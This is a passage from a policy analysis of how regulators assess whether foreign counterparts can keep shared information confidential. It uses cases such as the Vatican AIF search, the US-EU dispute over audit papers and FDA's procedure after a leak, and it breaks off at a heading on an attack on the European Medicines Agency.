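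Egmont treats reorganisations with similar care. When Germany moved its financial intelligence unit to the customs authority, the heads of the other units endorsed it as a new member. The EBA, by contrast, carried over its finding on China's bank regulator after a reorganisation there. Egmont's approach takes more work but tests independence better, because moving a unit to a new parent agency changes who can put pressure on it, even if its secrecy law stays the same.

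### The Vatican search

AIF's legal protections looked better than the NFIU's but did not stop the police. Its statutes, which Pope Francis approved in 2013, guaranteed the security and confidentiality of the information it held.

The trouble began with a Vatican investment in a London apartment building. In July and August 2019, the Vatican bank and the Vatican's auditor general each filed a complaint with the prosecutor, the Promoter of Justice. The prosecutor opened an investigation, and the police searched AIF and its director. In a statement carried by the Holy See Press Office's *Comunicato Stampa dell'Autorità di Informazione Finanziaria (AIF)* (2019), AIF's board said the search concerned an ongoing AIF case involving several foreign jurisdictions. The board had held an internal inquiry and found no wrongdoing by the director or any other employee.

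The police had taken more than 15 communications between AIF and the five foreign units. On 4 October, three days after the search, AIF told those units what had happened and warned that it could not rule out the use of their information in court. Egmont cut off AIF's access to the secure web on 13 November.

AIF remained a member of Egmont, but it could do much less. Board member Marc Odendall resigned and told the Associated Press that there was no point in serving on the board of "an empty shell", as America's *Vatican financial watchdog now a 'shell' after being raided by police* (2019) reported. During the suspension, AIF received no requests or intelligence from foreign units. It sent seven communications, all to Italy by certified courier, and had to wait until Egmont reconnected it to receive the replies.

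Access returned after AIF reached an agreement with the prosecutor. In a memorandum of 11 December 2019, they set out what would happen if prosecutors ever wanted AIF's files again:

1. An AIF official reviews the relevant documents from foreign units and makes a list of them.
2. AIF asks each foreign unit for permission to share its documents with the Vatican's judicial authorities.
3. If a unit refuses, the judicial authorities have to request the documents through mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which governments ask each other for evidence.

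Egmont's president lifted the suspension on the night of 22 January 2020, ten weeks after it began. AIF's new president, Carmelo Barbagallo, announced the decision the next day and cited AIF's explanation that the circumstances of the search had been extraordinary (Barbagallo, 2020, *Declaration of the President of the Financial Information Authority (AIF)*). Just over five months later, he called the memorandum crucial to restoring access (Barbagallo, 2020, *Remarks by the President of AIF, Mr Carmelo Barbagallo*).

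The memorandum is a sensible solution because it commits the office that ordered the search. A further promise from AIF would have achieved little, since AIF had not wanted to give up the files. Prosecutors can still pursue a crime under the arrangement, but the decision about foreign intelligence returns to the country that supplied it. The weakness is that both parties are Vatican offices, and their agreement would have to hold during another bitter dispute between Vatican institutions.

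The Council of Europe's evaluators, who visited in 2020, found no remaining problem with AIF's independence but were worried about its staff. AIF's president, its director and the manager of its intelligence office had all left, and by the end of 2019 the whole intelligence team had gone. None of the new employees had worked in a financial intelligence unit before. This matters to a foreign sender because the people who knew what it had sent, and on what conditions, had left.

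Nigeria took much longer than the Vatican to regain access, mainly because its legislature had to amend a statute to fix the problem. At the Vatican, the regulator's own rules were adequate, but the police and prosecutor could get around them. A sender that interviews only the regulator could easily miss this kind of risk, so it should also find out what the local prosecutor believes he may seize and whether he has ever agreed to limits.

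### What reviews of drug and nuclear regulators can add

Drug and nuclear regulators undergo international reviews, which a sender may want to rely on. The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses national drug regulators with its Global Benchmarking Tool. *New revision of WHO Global Benchmarking Tool (GBT)*, from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, explains that reviewers rate a regulator on detailed indicators, each with a fact sheet to keep the ratings consistent. The results help determine the regulator's maturity level. WHO's *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs)* (2026) names the regulators at levels 3 and 4.

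WHO (2021) includes independence in its principles of good regulatory practice. A regulator needs two kinds of independence. It must be free to make its own decisions, such as rejecting a vaccine that the health minister wants to buy, and free to keep a file from the minister. It could have the first freedom without the second if the minister respects its scientific judgement but has a legal right to see its papers.

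A maturity level is mainly evidence of how well a regulator is set up to do its job, which WHO (2019) describes as assuring the quality, safety and efficacy of medical products and the accuracy of product information. A high level suggests a competent organisation with good records, which makes the rest of an assessment easier, but it does not show that the regulator can refuse a request from the police.

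The IAEA's peer reviews of nuclear regulators have the same limitation because they focus on safety. A sender can still use both kinds of review. It could ask the regulator for the parts on its governance and funding, then ask its own questions about who can demand files.

International standards for financial supervisors are more helpful. Egmont's 2018 paper notes that the standards for banking, insurance and securities supervisors all call for freedom from political and industry interference, and also require supervisors to protect information. An evaluation against one of those standards is therefore more likely to contain evidence about both independence and information protection.

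### When an intelligence service can demand help

AIF could at least tell its partners what the police had taken, but a regulator that has to help an intelligence service may not be able to tell anyone.

Suppose a regulator's secrecy law is as strict as the sender's, but the country's intelligence law obliges every organisation to assist the intelligence services. An equivalence finding would not settle whether the regulator is safe. EBA's finding on China's financial regulator, for example, cites no intelligence law at all. The assessor has to read the intelligence law alongside the secrecy law and answer several questions:

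- Does the duty to assist apply to public bodies such as the regulator?
- If the two laws conflict, which one prevails?
- Can the regulator refuse, or ask a court to decide?
- May it tell the foreign sender that it has received a demand?

If the intelligence law forbids the regulator from warning the sender about compelled disclosures, the usual promise to report them is useless, and years without a reported incident are almost no evidence that the information has stayed confidential. The head of the regulator may sign a confidentiality commitment in good faith but lack the power to keep it.

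There is a case for failing any regulator subject to such a law. The sender could not detect a disclosure, and the owner of a trade secret would have no realistic remedy if the intelligence service passed the secret to a domestic manufacturer. The law also applies no matter how honest the regulator's staff are.

The case against this rule is that a broad legal duty to help with national security does not show that anyone has used it to obtain a regulator's files. Intelligence services probably have little interest in most supervisory correspondence. Failing every regulator under such a duty would also do harm, because a bank supervisor might not learn about a problem at a foreign parent until it had spread to the local subsidiary. And if the sender applied the rule consistently, it might have to fail some close allies, since governments commonly have some legal power to compel organisations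 to help.

A more workable rule is to assume that the intelligence service will read whatever the regulator receives. If the sender would accept that, it need not treat the intelligence law as an obstacle to sending the file. A summary of a bank's capital position might well pass this test, but a valuable manufacturing process or a description of a nuclear plant's security weaknesses would not. With this rule, the sender doesn't have to guess how often a foreign service uses its powers, which it is unlikely ever to find out.

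In some countries, the agency itself may use confidential information on the government's behalf, so the government may not need to obtain the file. The chair of the Egmont Group has responded to allegations that some financial intelligence units used their powers to restrict or coerce civil society groups and critics of their governments. A unit that did this could still pass every test of its digital and physical security. The sender would be more likely to learn of the problem from local journalists and lawyers than from the unit itself.

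### How much independence is enough?

No government gives a regulator complete independence. Someone has to appoint its head, approve its budget and hold it to account, and each of these powers brings some influence. Egmont has given existing members until 30 November 2028 to meet its revised requirements, and they can ask for longer, which suggests they still have some way to go. Until then, Egmont will not sanction a unit for falling short as long as it is making demonstrable efforts to comply.

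Transparency International's *Financial Intelligence Units* (2019) points out that every model in use for these units has advantages and disadvantages, and that no single design suits all countries. A unit inside a police force may get useful information quickly but find it harder to keep its files separate. A standalone agency has more control over its files, but a small one may struggle to pay for good security.

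American regulators would not fully meet this standard either. Egmont expects a unit to be able to sign its own information-exchange agreements with foreign partners, whereas the State Department has put the NRC's draft arrangements through a government-wide review. FDA's power to certify a counterpart ultimately belongs to a cabinet member, and other parts of the government regularly ask its drug centre for non-public information. None of this shows that either agency is unsafe. Reviewing the text of an agreement is very different from reading the files an agency later receives under it. But a foreign regulator would be right to ask FDA how often it refuses those requests.

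A foreign regulator should also reassess an American agency if a president dismisses its leaders or brings more of its decisions under White House control. Even if the secrecy statutes stay the same, the remaining officials may be less willing to refuse requests for confidential information after seeing what happened to their colleagues. A dismissal over policy does not prove that anyone has taken a confidential file, so the foreign regulator should look for signs that access has changed, such as staff arriving from other departments, new orders to share data, or a move to a shared computer system. The same checks would be reasonable in any country where a new government replaced the head of a regulator.

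Independence is a matter of degree, but a sender can still use it as a pass-or-fail test by applying it to one file at a time. The sender lists the people in the other country who would want the file and could press the regulator for it. For each person, either the regulator must be able to refuse or the sender must be willing to let that person read the file. For example, a drug regulator might be part of a health ministry that also owns a vaccine factory. The regulator might pass for an inspection report on a foreign maker of painkillers, because the ministry has little use for the contents. It would fail for a file on a rival's vaccine process unless it could show that the ministry had no way to get the file.

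## Judging reciprocity

A counterpart that passes the tests of law, security practice and independence can probably keep a file safe, but the sender may still want something in return. Officials call this reciprocity, a word they use for three different things.

| Kind of reciprocity | What the sender asks | A counterpart that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Equal protection | Does each of us guard the other's information equally well? | A helpful regulator whose country's access law has no exemption for foreign files |
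| Equal access | Can each of us get the same kinds of information from the other? | A regulator with excellent secrecy whose law forbids it to share anything abroad |
| Equal benefit | Is what we receive worth as much as what we give? | A small regulator that shares everything it has, little of which the sender needs |

A counterpart can satisfy one of these and fail another. Before 2010, US law protected the American audit regulator's files so strictly that the regulator could not show them to European regulators. It could protect information well but could not offer equal access.

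### Equal protection: how the United States guards foreign drug files

The earlier tests cover whether a counterpart will protect the sender's file. Equal protection also requires the sender to be equally trustworthy, so a Portuguese official considering sending an inspection report to FDA has to assess whether the United States would protect it.

The main provision to read is section 708(b) of the drug statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21*. Congress passed it in 2012, along with the rule on certifying foreign governments. It lets FDA refuse freedom-of-information requests for foreign drug information that meets three conditions:

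- The information concerns a factory inspection, belongs to an investigation, alerts the United States to the possible need for one, or concerns a drug with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm.
- The foreign agency provided it voluntarily, on condition that the US government not release it to the public.
- A written agreement covers it.

Because of these conditions, section 708(b) doesn't protect a foreign regulator's draft assessment of an ordinary new drug when no inspection or safety alarm is involved. The section doesn't cover food or medical devices either.

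The protection also expires. The agreement is supposed to specify when, and if it doesn't, the protection lasts no more than 36 months. After that, the ordinary exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act still apply, so the file does not automatically become public, but those exemptions are more work to use and less certain.

Suppose Portugal's veterinary regulator, DGAV, sends FDA an inspection report on an antibiotics factory under an agreement with no date. If a rival company requests the report a year later, FDA can refuse under section 708(b) without arguing about the contents. If the rival asks again after four years, FDA has to find an exemption for each part it withholds. DSCU's *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024), a textbook from the Pentagon's school for officials who handle arms sales, lists the nine exemptions. Trade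 secrets have their own exemption, so the factory's process should be safe. An inspector's remark that the manager didn't seem to understand the cleaning procedure is harder to protect. It might count as a law-enforcement record. The exemption for internal deliberations covers memoranda within and between agencies, so a Portuguese inspector's opinion may not qualify.

Section 708(b) never allows an official to withhold information from Congress or to disobey an American court order. These exceptions to confidentiality are broad but not unusual. The Basel Committee accepts similar ones for bank supervisors, though EU banking law is stricter about parliamentary inquiries. A European assessor looking for equivalence would have to count them against the United States. How much they matter depends on the information being shared. A congressional committee investigating foreign drug factories might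 well want DGAV's report but would have little interest in a routine alert about a mislabelled batch.

FDA addresses the risk from Congress and the courts mainly by promising to give notice. Its commitments to foreign regulators mirror the ones it asks them to sign. In March 2023, FDA promised to warn DGAV promptly of any judicial or legislative demand for its information, to try to keep that information from the public, and to report relevant changes in the law. DGAV had made the same promises to FDA. FDA also made much the same promises to DG GROWTH, the European Commission department then responsible for health technology and cosmetics. Notice is especially important for DG GROWTH's information because section 708(b) covers only drugs.

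Notice gives the foreign regulator, or the company whose secrets are at risk, time to ask a judge or a committee for confidential handling, but no power to veto disclosure. FDA does not promise to give notice of ordinary freedom-of-information requests or requests from other federal agencies.

The commitment to DGAV sets no period of protection. It doesn't name section 708(b) among the laws FDA relies on, though it cites all nine exemptions, and the section takes effect through one of them. So DGAV would do well to ask whether FDA regards the commitments they exchanged as the written agreement that section 708(b) requires. FDA probably does, since it relies on the same kind of document when it sends trade secrets abroad. But both commitments disclaim any intention to create legal obligations, and the section does not apply without an agreement.

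The expiry date is the easiest weakness to fix. Congress set no maximum, so a foreign regulator can ask for twenty years. If the United States agrees to a long period in writing, an assessor could reasonably judge it able to protect inspection reports and safety alerts. Candid opinions about ordinary drugs are riskier, and a regulator should send them only if it could tolerate their publication in the United States.

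### Equal access: the dispute over audit papers

An auditor's working papers record what the auditor checked in a company's books and what it found, so they contain many of the company's secrets. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies with shares on American exchanges. Many of those firms are European. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (U.S. Code, *Title 15*) requires a foreign firm that audits such a company to produce its working papers when the board asks. EU law forbids European firms to hand them over unless several conditions are met, including a reciprocal arrangement between the two sides' regulators.

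The act let the board share its inspection files with other American authorities but not with foreign regulators. As Compliance Week reported, the board was asking for information abroad that it could not provide in return. Michel Barnier, the EU's internal market commissioner, wanted "reciprocal access to confidential information" and denied that Europe was blocking the board, according to Accountancy Age's *Barnier*. He said the issue had come up with the American authorities in February 2009.

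The board could fairly reply that American law placed no comparable limits on a foreign regulator that wanted working papers from an American firm. Mark Olson, an earlier chairman, had made this point, as The Accountant's *Foreign audit watchdogs have greater* reported. The two sides were talking about different documents. A French regulator might get an American firm's working papers, but not the board's findings from inspecting that firm. European regulators said they needed the board's own documents for their investigations.

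Congress removed an obstacle to equal access in July 2010, when it passed the Dodd-Frank Act. The board may now share its files with a foreign audit regulator that gives whatever confidentiality assurances the board requests. The regulator must also describe its information systems and controls, and its country's laws on access to information. It doesn't have to offer any information in return.

On 1 September, the European Commission (2010) declared the audit authorities of the United States and Australia adequate, which allowed EU countries to send them working papers. Some inspections still did not resume, because each EU country had to agree its own reciprocal arrangement with the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and deal with data protection. In October the board still could not inspect firms in some countries. It threatened to stop registering new firms from those countries,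 according to Accountancy Age's *Regulator could bar European auditors practicing in US* (2010). Without registration, a firm could not audit companies listed in the United States.

An adequacy decision combines two kinds of reciprocity, protection and access. The Commission checks that a foreign authority forbids current and former staff to disclose confidential information, and that it has the legal power to send similar documents to Europe. The Commission has put a time limit on most of these decisions.

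| Country | Period the Commission set | Its reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | August 2013 to July 2016 | The two sides did not rely on each other's oversight |
| United States | August 2016 to July 2022 | American authorities wanted to evaluate European oversight further before relying on it |
| China | 15 November 2019 to 14 November 2024 | The EU had little practical experience of cooperating with China |
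| United States | August 2022 to July 2028 | The two sides still did not fully rely on each other, and the arrangement rested on reciprocity |
| United Kingdom | From October 2025, with no end date | None |

The American time limits reflect the European Commission's wish for mutual reliance, in which each side would accept the other's oversight and would rarely need the other's working papers. The Commission gave a similar reason for the earlier limits in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/1156* (2016). The limits have little to do with secrecy. When the Commission renewed its approval in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/1297* (2022), a committee of European audit regulators had just found that the American legal framework had not fundamentally changed since 2016. By 2022 the two sides had made some progress toward mutual reliance. They had carried out joint inspections,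 and the board relied to some extent on a few European regulators' own inspections.

A deadline gives both sides a reason to keep negotiating, but attaching it to a finding about secrecy is confusing. An outsider who sees that the American decision expires in 2028 may think the Commission doubts whether the board can keep secrets. The deadline would be clearer in the working arrangements, where the countries agree what each will share.

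The Commission had a better reason for limiting its decision on China. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1874* (2019) approved the Ministry of Finance and the securities regulator but acknowledged that cooperation had barely begun. Several years of exchanges could show how the two bodies handled European files, so it made sense to review the approval later. The Commission based its approval on Chinese law. It described the securities regulator as operating under the State Council, China's cabinet, but did not discuss whether either body could refuse a request from the rest of the government. The Commission also wanted to help European companies enter China's capital market, which would benefit the EU but has no bearing on whether China will protect the papers.

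Britain is the most symmetrical case. British law has the same requirement as EU law, so working papers can move between Britain and the EU only after each side has approved the other. Britain had already approved every EU country when *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1992* (2025) approved its audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council. The decision still refers to a review "before the end of its period of application", although it has no end date.

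Two regulators can give each other the same access to information without protecting it equally. Sarbanes-Oxley lets the board pass on material it receives during an inspection to the US Attorney General, financial regulators and, for criminal investigations, state attorneys general, all of whom must keep it confidential. But in 2016 the European Commission expected EU countries to ensure that the American authorities used European papers only to oversee and investigate auditors. A European regulator therefore needs to restrict these transfers in its own arrangement with the board.

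Access can also disappear if a government reorganises its regulators. In 2025 Congress considered moving the board's work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. European audit regulators warned that no American body would then be able to inspect EU auditors for a long time, probably a few years (Ho, 2025, *European Audit Regulators Warn*). None of their agreements with the board allowed its responsibilities to pass to the SEC. The EU had approved the SEC in 2022, but only for investigations.

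### Equal benefit: the American rule for military secrets

Most regulators leave the value of an exchange to officials' judgement. The Pentagon makes it a formal condition of sharing classified military information with a foreign government. DSCU lists five conditions, all of which a disclosure must normally meet:

1. It is consistent with American foreign policy and national security objectives.
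2. If the information leaked, the risk to America's military position would not be unreasonable.
3. The recipient will give the information "substantially the same degree of security protection" as the United States does.
4. The United States will gain benefits "at least equivalent" in value to what it gives away.
5. Officials share no more than the purpose requires.

The conditions go back to a presidential memorandum, NSDM 119, and the Pentagon applies them through a directive. The Pentagon reissued the directive on 7 November 2023 and restricts access to its text, according to the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*. The two conditions on protection and benefit are worded almost the same in DSCU's 2024 textbook as in an older public version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations*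 (1992).

The 1992 directive also treats a security agreement as evidence that a government intends to protect American secrets. To judge whether the government can do so, officials use embassy assessments, CIA risk assessments, survey team reports and past experience. An official who wants an exception to the policy cannot simply write that the government has received secrets before and that nobody knows of a leak. Drug regulators could adopt that rule when they decide whether a counterpart has shown that it can protect information.

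The United States has general security agreements with about 72 countries. American teams visit those governments and their defence industries to examine how they vet staff and protect information, factories and buildings. The agreements are reciprocal, so those governments may also send teams to the United States. FDA's commitments to DGAV and DG GROWTH, however, give neither side a right to inspect the other.

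Officials prove equal benefit mostly by argument. The 1992 directive gave three examples of benefits an official might describe: information that the other government provides in exchange, the technical or military gain from a joint project, and the advantage to the United States of a stronger ally. The last example lets an ally with no secrets to trade pass the test, but it also makes the test much less exact than "at least equivalent" suggests, because nobody can calculate whether an ally's readiness is worth as much as a radar manual. The condition is still useful because an official has to write down the expected benefit, which a colleague can then challenge.

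American intelligence agencies have a looser rule. *ICPG 403.1*, guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, says a disclosure should bring an "identifiable benefit", and obtaining commensurate information is only one example. This rule probably suits a civilian regulator better. A drug regulator might share a file to prevent deaths in another country, and it would be odd to make its staff prove that the United States gained as much as it gave.

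### How strict should reciprocity be?

The best argument for strict reciprocity is that it gives a weaker partner a reason to improve. A regulator that already receives everything it wants has little reason to ask its parliament for a new secrecy exemption or for permission to share its own files. The audit dispute partly supports this. Europe withheld working papers, and Congress removed the ban on sharing within about 18 months of the issue coming up. But Congress was already writing an enormous financial reform bill and could easily add a clause to it. Without that bill, the dispute might have lasted much longer.

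The board's experience in China shows that a sender can apply pressure without withholding information. Under a 2020 American law, Chinese companies could be removed from American exchanges if the board could not inspect their auditors. According to PCAOB's *All International Updates*, the board secured complete access in December 2022 and published its first inspection reports from mainland China and Hong Kong in May 2023. Because the companies wanted American investors, the board did not have to offer valuable files in return for access, but few regulators have comparable leverage.

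Withholding information works only if the counterpart can do what the sender wants. Congress could amend a statute, but a regulator without a laboratory cannot produce test results, even if a foreign agency stops sending it reports. While the information is withheld, other people suffer. Accountancy Age reported that the audit dispute threatened to hamper any American investigation into the audit of Lehman Brothers, the bank that collapsed in 2008. A hampered investigation would have harmed investors more than either regulator.

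A strict reciprocity rule for sharing information about medicines could lead to deaths. Suppose FDA discovers a poison in a cough syrup on sale in a country whose regulator has never sent it anything useful. Children there need the warning as much as children in Germany do. American law doesn't require FDA to ask for anything in return when it alerts a certified government to a dangerous drug, or when it shares commercial information to protect public health under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 20.89* (2015). The recipient only has to protect the information it receives.

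Even the military rule allowed an exception in emergencies. Under the 1992 directive, an American commander facing actual or imminent hostilities could give information classified as high as top secret to an ally taking part in the operation. The commander reported the disclosure afterwards, and the Pentagon decided whether to limit further disclosures. If commanders could share military secrets on those terms, a drug regulator should not delay a warning because the recipient has not reciprocated.

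Concerns about equal access or equal benefit should therefore never delay an urgent warning. Weak protection is a more serious objection, but the sender can often address it by leaving out the confidential details. To take a poisoned syrup off the shelves, a regulator needs the product's name, the batch numbers and the contaminant, but rarely the manufacturing process. It may also need a supplier's name to trace other products. The sender then has to weigh the company's loss from a leak against the deaths that withholding the name might cause. The company has a weak claim to keep its suppliers secret if its product is killing people.

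### A small regulator with little to offer

Strict reciprocity is hardest on small regulators. Suppose an island's drug regulator has 12 employees and no laboratory. The island imports all its medicines, many from American factories, and the regulator asks FDA for inspection reports on five of those factories. It inspects no factories itself, so it has no reports to send back.

If FDA measured equal benefit by counting documents, the island would fail. But it may have other things FDA could use, such as reports of side effects, samples of suspicious medicines, or customs records showing how a counterfeit batch arrived. It could also agree to give FDA any relevant information it holds. That is a fair form of equal access, because the two regulators would be equally open even though one has much more to share. By the Pentagon's reasoning about allies, a competent regulator on the island is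 a benefit in itself, since it might notice a dangerous product before that product reaches anyone else.

However, FDA should not relax its standard for protection. A trade secret is worth as much to a competitor whether it leaks from a large agency or a small one. Being small has some advantages, since a file that only two people can open is easier to control. But the island may have no security specialist, and its officials may be related to the people who import its medicines. FDA could start by sharing redacted reports, or let the island's staff read the full ones without keeping copies.

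However well the island protected its files, the law would let FDA send it trade secrets from an inspection only if its government had the authority to obtain them some other way. A large regulator can usually demand them from the manufacturer, but the island may never have passed a law giving its regulator that power. The island could pass such a law, and FDA would do more good by explaining what it needs to contain than by waiting for the island to offer something in return.

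The island would also have a strong reason to be careful with whatever it received. FDA acknowledges in its commitment to DGAV that a public disclosure could seriously jeopardise their future dealings. Unlike a large European regulator, the island could not send its own inspectors to America if it lost access to FDA's reports.

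## Deciding what to send, and acting when protection fails

After testing a counterpart's law, security and independence, the sender has to combine three findings into one decision. Averaging a score for each finding can lead the sender to approve a counterpart with one dangerous weakness.

### Why an average can mislead

Suppose a drug agency wants to send a foreign regulator a file describing a manufacturing process. The agency scores the regulator out of 10 on each of the three tests, and has decided that a file this sensitive needs at least 6 on each.

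| Test | Score | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 9 | 6 | Pass |
| Security | 3 | 6 | Fail |
| Independence | 8 | 6 | Pass |
| Average | 6.7 | None | Looks acceptable |

The average is (9 + 3 + 8) ÷ 3, or about 6.7, so a sender that relied on it would probably approve the transfer. Under a pass-or-fail test on security, the sender would refuse it. If the regulator's parliament perfected the secrecy law, the average would rise to 7, but an intruder could copy the file as easily as before.

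Strength in one area does little to offset weakness in another. Suppose that each year the regulator has a 1% chance of losing the file through a legal demand, a 20% chance through poor security, and a 2% chance through pressure from a ministry. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (0.99 × 0.80 × 0.98), or 22.4%. A perfect secrecy law would reduce that only to 21.6%, while cutting the security risk to 2% would reduce it to 4.9%.

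Pass-or-fail tests have drawbacks too. The difference between a 5 and a 6 may depend on which official did the scoring, so a counterpart just below the mark deserves a closer look before the sender refuses it. The pass mark also has to match the sensitivity of the file. A regulator that fails the test for more sensitive files could still safely receive a recall notice that the sender will publish next week, because an early leak would do little harm. Averages are still useful for comparing counterparts that have passed every test, such as when the sender can work closely with only a few.

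Tax authorities use a pass-or-fail test on a large scale. Under an international standard, governments automatically tell each other about bank accounts held by each other's residents. A country that does not meet the confidentiality and security requirements sends data but receives none. In 2019 Switzerland had 75 partners and withheld data from eight for this reason, according to the Swiss Federal Tax Administration's *Exchange of information with 75 countries on around 3.1 million financial accounts* (2019). The eight included Bulgaria, Romania and Cyprus, which had all been in the EU for more than a decade.

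Such refusals are not rare. Switzerland withheld data from 14 of its 101 partners in 2022 because of these requirements (Federal Tax Administration, *Exchange of information with 101 countries on around 3.4 million financial accounts*), and from 14 of 108 in 2024 (The Swiss Times, *Tax administration exchanges 3.7 million account details*, 2024). The EBA, by contrast, has never published a refusal. A regulator can apparently say publicly that some partners don't meet its requirements and still cooperate with them, since the countries that failed kept sending their own data to Switzerland.

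### How the risk grows with each recipient

Even if every counterpart passes the assessment, sending the same file to many of them can create a substantial risk. Suppose ten counterparts each have an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An eleventh recipient would add about 1.6 percentage points. A sender willing to accept a total risk of 5% a year could send the file to at most two counterparts.

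The risk grows with time in the same way. One counterpart that keeps the file for ten years also has about an 18% chance of leaking it. If ten counterparts each keep it for ten years, the chance of at least one leak is about 87%.

Nobody knows the real yearly risk, and 2% is only an illustration. But the calculation shows that officials who approve transfers one at a time can easily miss the combined risk, because each transfer may look safe on its own. This is a particular concern at an agency like FDA, where dozens of officials can send information abroad. For its most sensitive files, a sender should keep a list of everyone who has a copy and limit their number.

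Leaks may not be independent, however. Several regulators may use the same software or hire the same contractor, so a single failure could expose all of them. They may also pass the file to each other. And a file can suddenly become valuable to thieves everywhere, as files on COVID-19 vaccines did in 2020.

Suppose the risk for each of the ten counterparts is 1% in nine years out of ten and 11% in the tenth, when someone discovers a serious flaw in software they all use. The average is still 2%. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% in an ordinary year and 69% in the bad year, or about 15% overall. That is slightly lower than the 18% for independent leaks, because more of the leaks happen together. But the bad year may be much harder for the sender to manage, because it could face several breaches at once, possibly while the same flaw threatens its own systems.

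### Choices between yes and no

A counterpart that fails the test for receiving a complete file may still be able to receive part of it or read it under supervision. Each condition helps with particular weaknesses, so the sender should choose conditions based on which test the counterpart failed.

| Condition | Example | Weakness it helps with | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The sender removes process temperatures from an inspection report | Any | The recipient may need the missing details |
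| Named purpose | The recipient may use the report only to decide whether to inspect one factory | A law that permits many uses | A thief will ignore the restriction |
| Named readers | The agreement lists three inspectors who may open the file | Loose access inside the agency | A minister may order one of them to hand it over |
| Expiry date | The recipient deletes the file after a year and confirms this in writing | Poor long-term storage | Copies may survive in notes, backups or archives |
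| Reading under the sender's control | The recipient's inspectors read the file in the sender's office | Poor security, or an access law with no suitable exemption | The readers may repeat what they remember |

Redaction is the most reliable condition because a counterpart can't leak what it never received. The sender should ask what decision the counterpart has to make and which facts it needs to make it. If the counterpart only wants to know whether a factory is clean, it probably doesn't need the product's recipe.

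A named purpose and a list of permitted readers are only promises, so they are weak protection against a dishonest counterpart. They are still worth having because they make violations easier to recognise. If an official who is not on the list has the file, neither side can claim that the agreement was unclear.

An expiry date can greatly reduce the risk. In the earlier example, ten counterparts that deleted the file after one year would together have an 18% chance of leaking it, compared with 87% if they kept it for a decade. But the law may require the recipient to keep official records. In its 2023 guide on unauthorised disclosures, FDA tells staff to seek advice if someone who has received a file by mistake is legally unable to destroy it. The sender should find out about any such duty before it sends the file.

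FDA's regulation on foreign officials, reproduced by FindLaw, lets visiting foreign scientists see confidential commercial information on FDA's premises during a joint review or long-term training. The review must be in the interest of public health, and FDA must keep physical control of the information. Each scientist must sign a confidentiality commitment and give a written assurance about financial interests in the industry, based on the conflict-of-interest rules for FDA's advisory committees. The scientist's home agency must also provide the usual statement of authority and promise of confidentiality.

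Visiting scientists may see even trade secrets if the review or training requires it, and the regulation does not require the Commissioner to certify their home agency. That is reasonable for computer security, because the files never enter the home agency's systems. It is less reassuring about independence, because a scientist with no shares in a drug company may still return to a ministry that wants to know what she read.

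The NRC hosts staff from foreign regulators as foreign assignees. According to the NRC's *Foreign Assignee Program*, their home regulators generally choose them and pay their salaries. The NRC writes a security plan for each assignee and can control what they see during their stay, but their careers depend on their home regulators. A host should therefore limit assignees to the files they need for their work, even after it has come to know them well, and remind them before they leave that their duty of secrecy continues.

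Supervised reading also takes a lot of staff time, so it suits a few very sensitive files better than a steady exchange of reports. The drug agency in the invented example could send the foreign regulator a redacted report and invite two of the regulator's inspectors to read the full version. It could also explain which security problems the regulator must fix before receiving its own copy.

### FDA's procedure after a leak

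FDA's 2023 guide sets out what staff should do when a counterpart leaks information that FDA has shared:

1. The counterpart reports the incident as soon as possible, and no later than one day after discovering it. The deadline also covers suspected incidents. The counterpart should explain how serious the incident is and what it has done in response.
2. FDA staff make an initial assessment and decide whether to stop sharing until they have finished a full review. If the incident was a cyberattack or affected several parts of FDA, the agency's global policy office consults lawyers, internal investigators and security specialists.
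3. FDA asks the counterpart to tell whoever received the information that they may not use, copy, share or keep it. The recipient should return or destroy every copy and confirm this in writing.
4. FDA works out what kind of information leaked and who owns it. If it was a trade secret or commercial information, FDA asks the counterpart to notify the company. If it was personal information, FDA's privacy office decides what to do.
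5. FDA looks into the cause and considers asking for extra safeguards, such as better computer security, staff training or changes to the confidentiality commitment.
6. If FDA has stopped sharing, the affected parts of the agency decide whether to resume, in consultation with the global policy office and FDA's lawyers. The policy office may instead propose ending the commitment.

The one-day deadline for reporting breaches is strict, but it has gaps. The guide treats the deadline as already accepted in counterparts' commitments, but the first commitment from Portugal's DGAV, signed only weeks before the guide took effect, has no clause on reporting breaches. The deadline also runs from the discovery of a breach, so a counterpart that takes six months to notice an intruder can still report on time.

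Any FDA official with the authority to send non-public information abroad can also stop sharing it. This rule is sensible because FDA can reverse an unnecessary pause but may never recover a leaked file. The guide does not set out what a counterpart must prove before FDA resumes sharing, and officials who need the counterpart's help with their daily work may be tempted to resume too early.

The steps for notifying owners favour the agencies over the company. The counterpart that lost the information writes to the owner, and FDA wants it to avoid identifying the employee responsible or the person who received the information. Leaving out the employee's name is reasonable, but a company whose manufacturing process has leaked needs to know whether a competitor has it, and may want to go to court to stop its use. If the company asks FDA for the recipient's name, staff must consult FDA's lawyers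 and investigators. FDA can also write to the owner directly, using a model letter it has drafted, which would be better for a company that has never dealt with the foreign agency.

When FDA leaks a counterpart's information, it gives itself the same one-day deadline. It may tell the counterpart who the recipients were. FDA asks the counterpart to contact the affected companies and is not required to notify them itself.

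FDA records each incident in a tracker and gives the counterpart one of three standings: "positive" if it has had no previous issues, "previous disclosures" if it has, or "not sharing". A counterpart gets the same "previous disclosures" standing whether an official once sent an email to the wrong address or sold a file. The tracker records the type of incident separately, but the standing could give counterparts a reason to keep quiet about small mistakes. FDA would learn more if it gave them credit for reporting incidents promptly.

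### The attack on the European Medicines Agency

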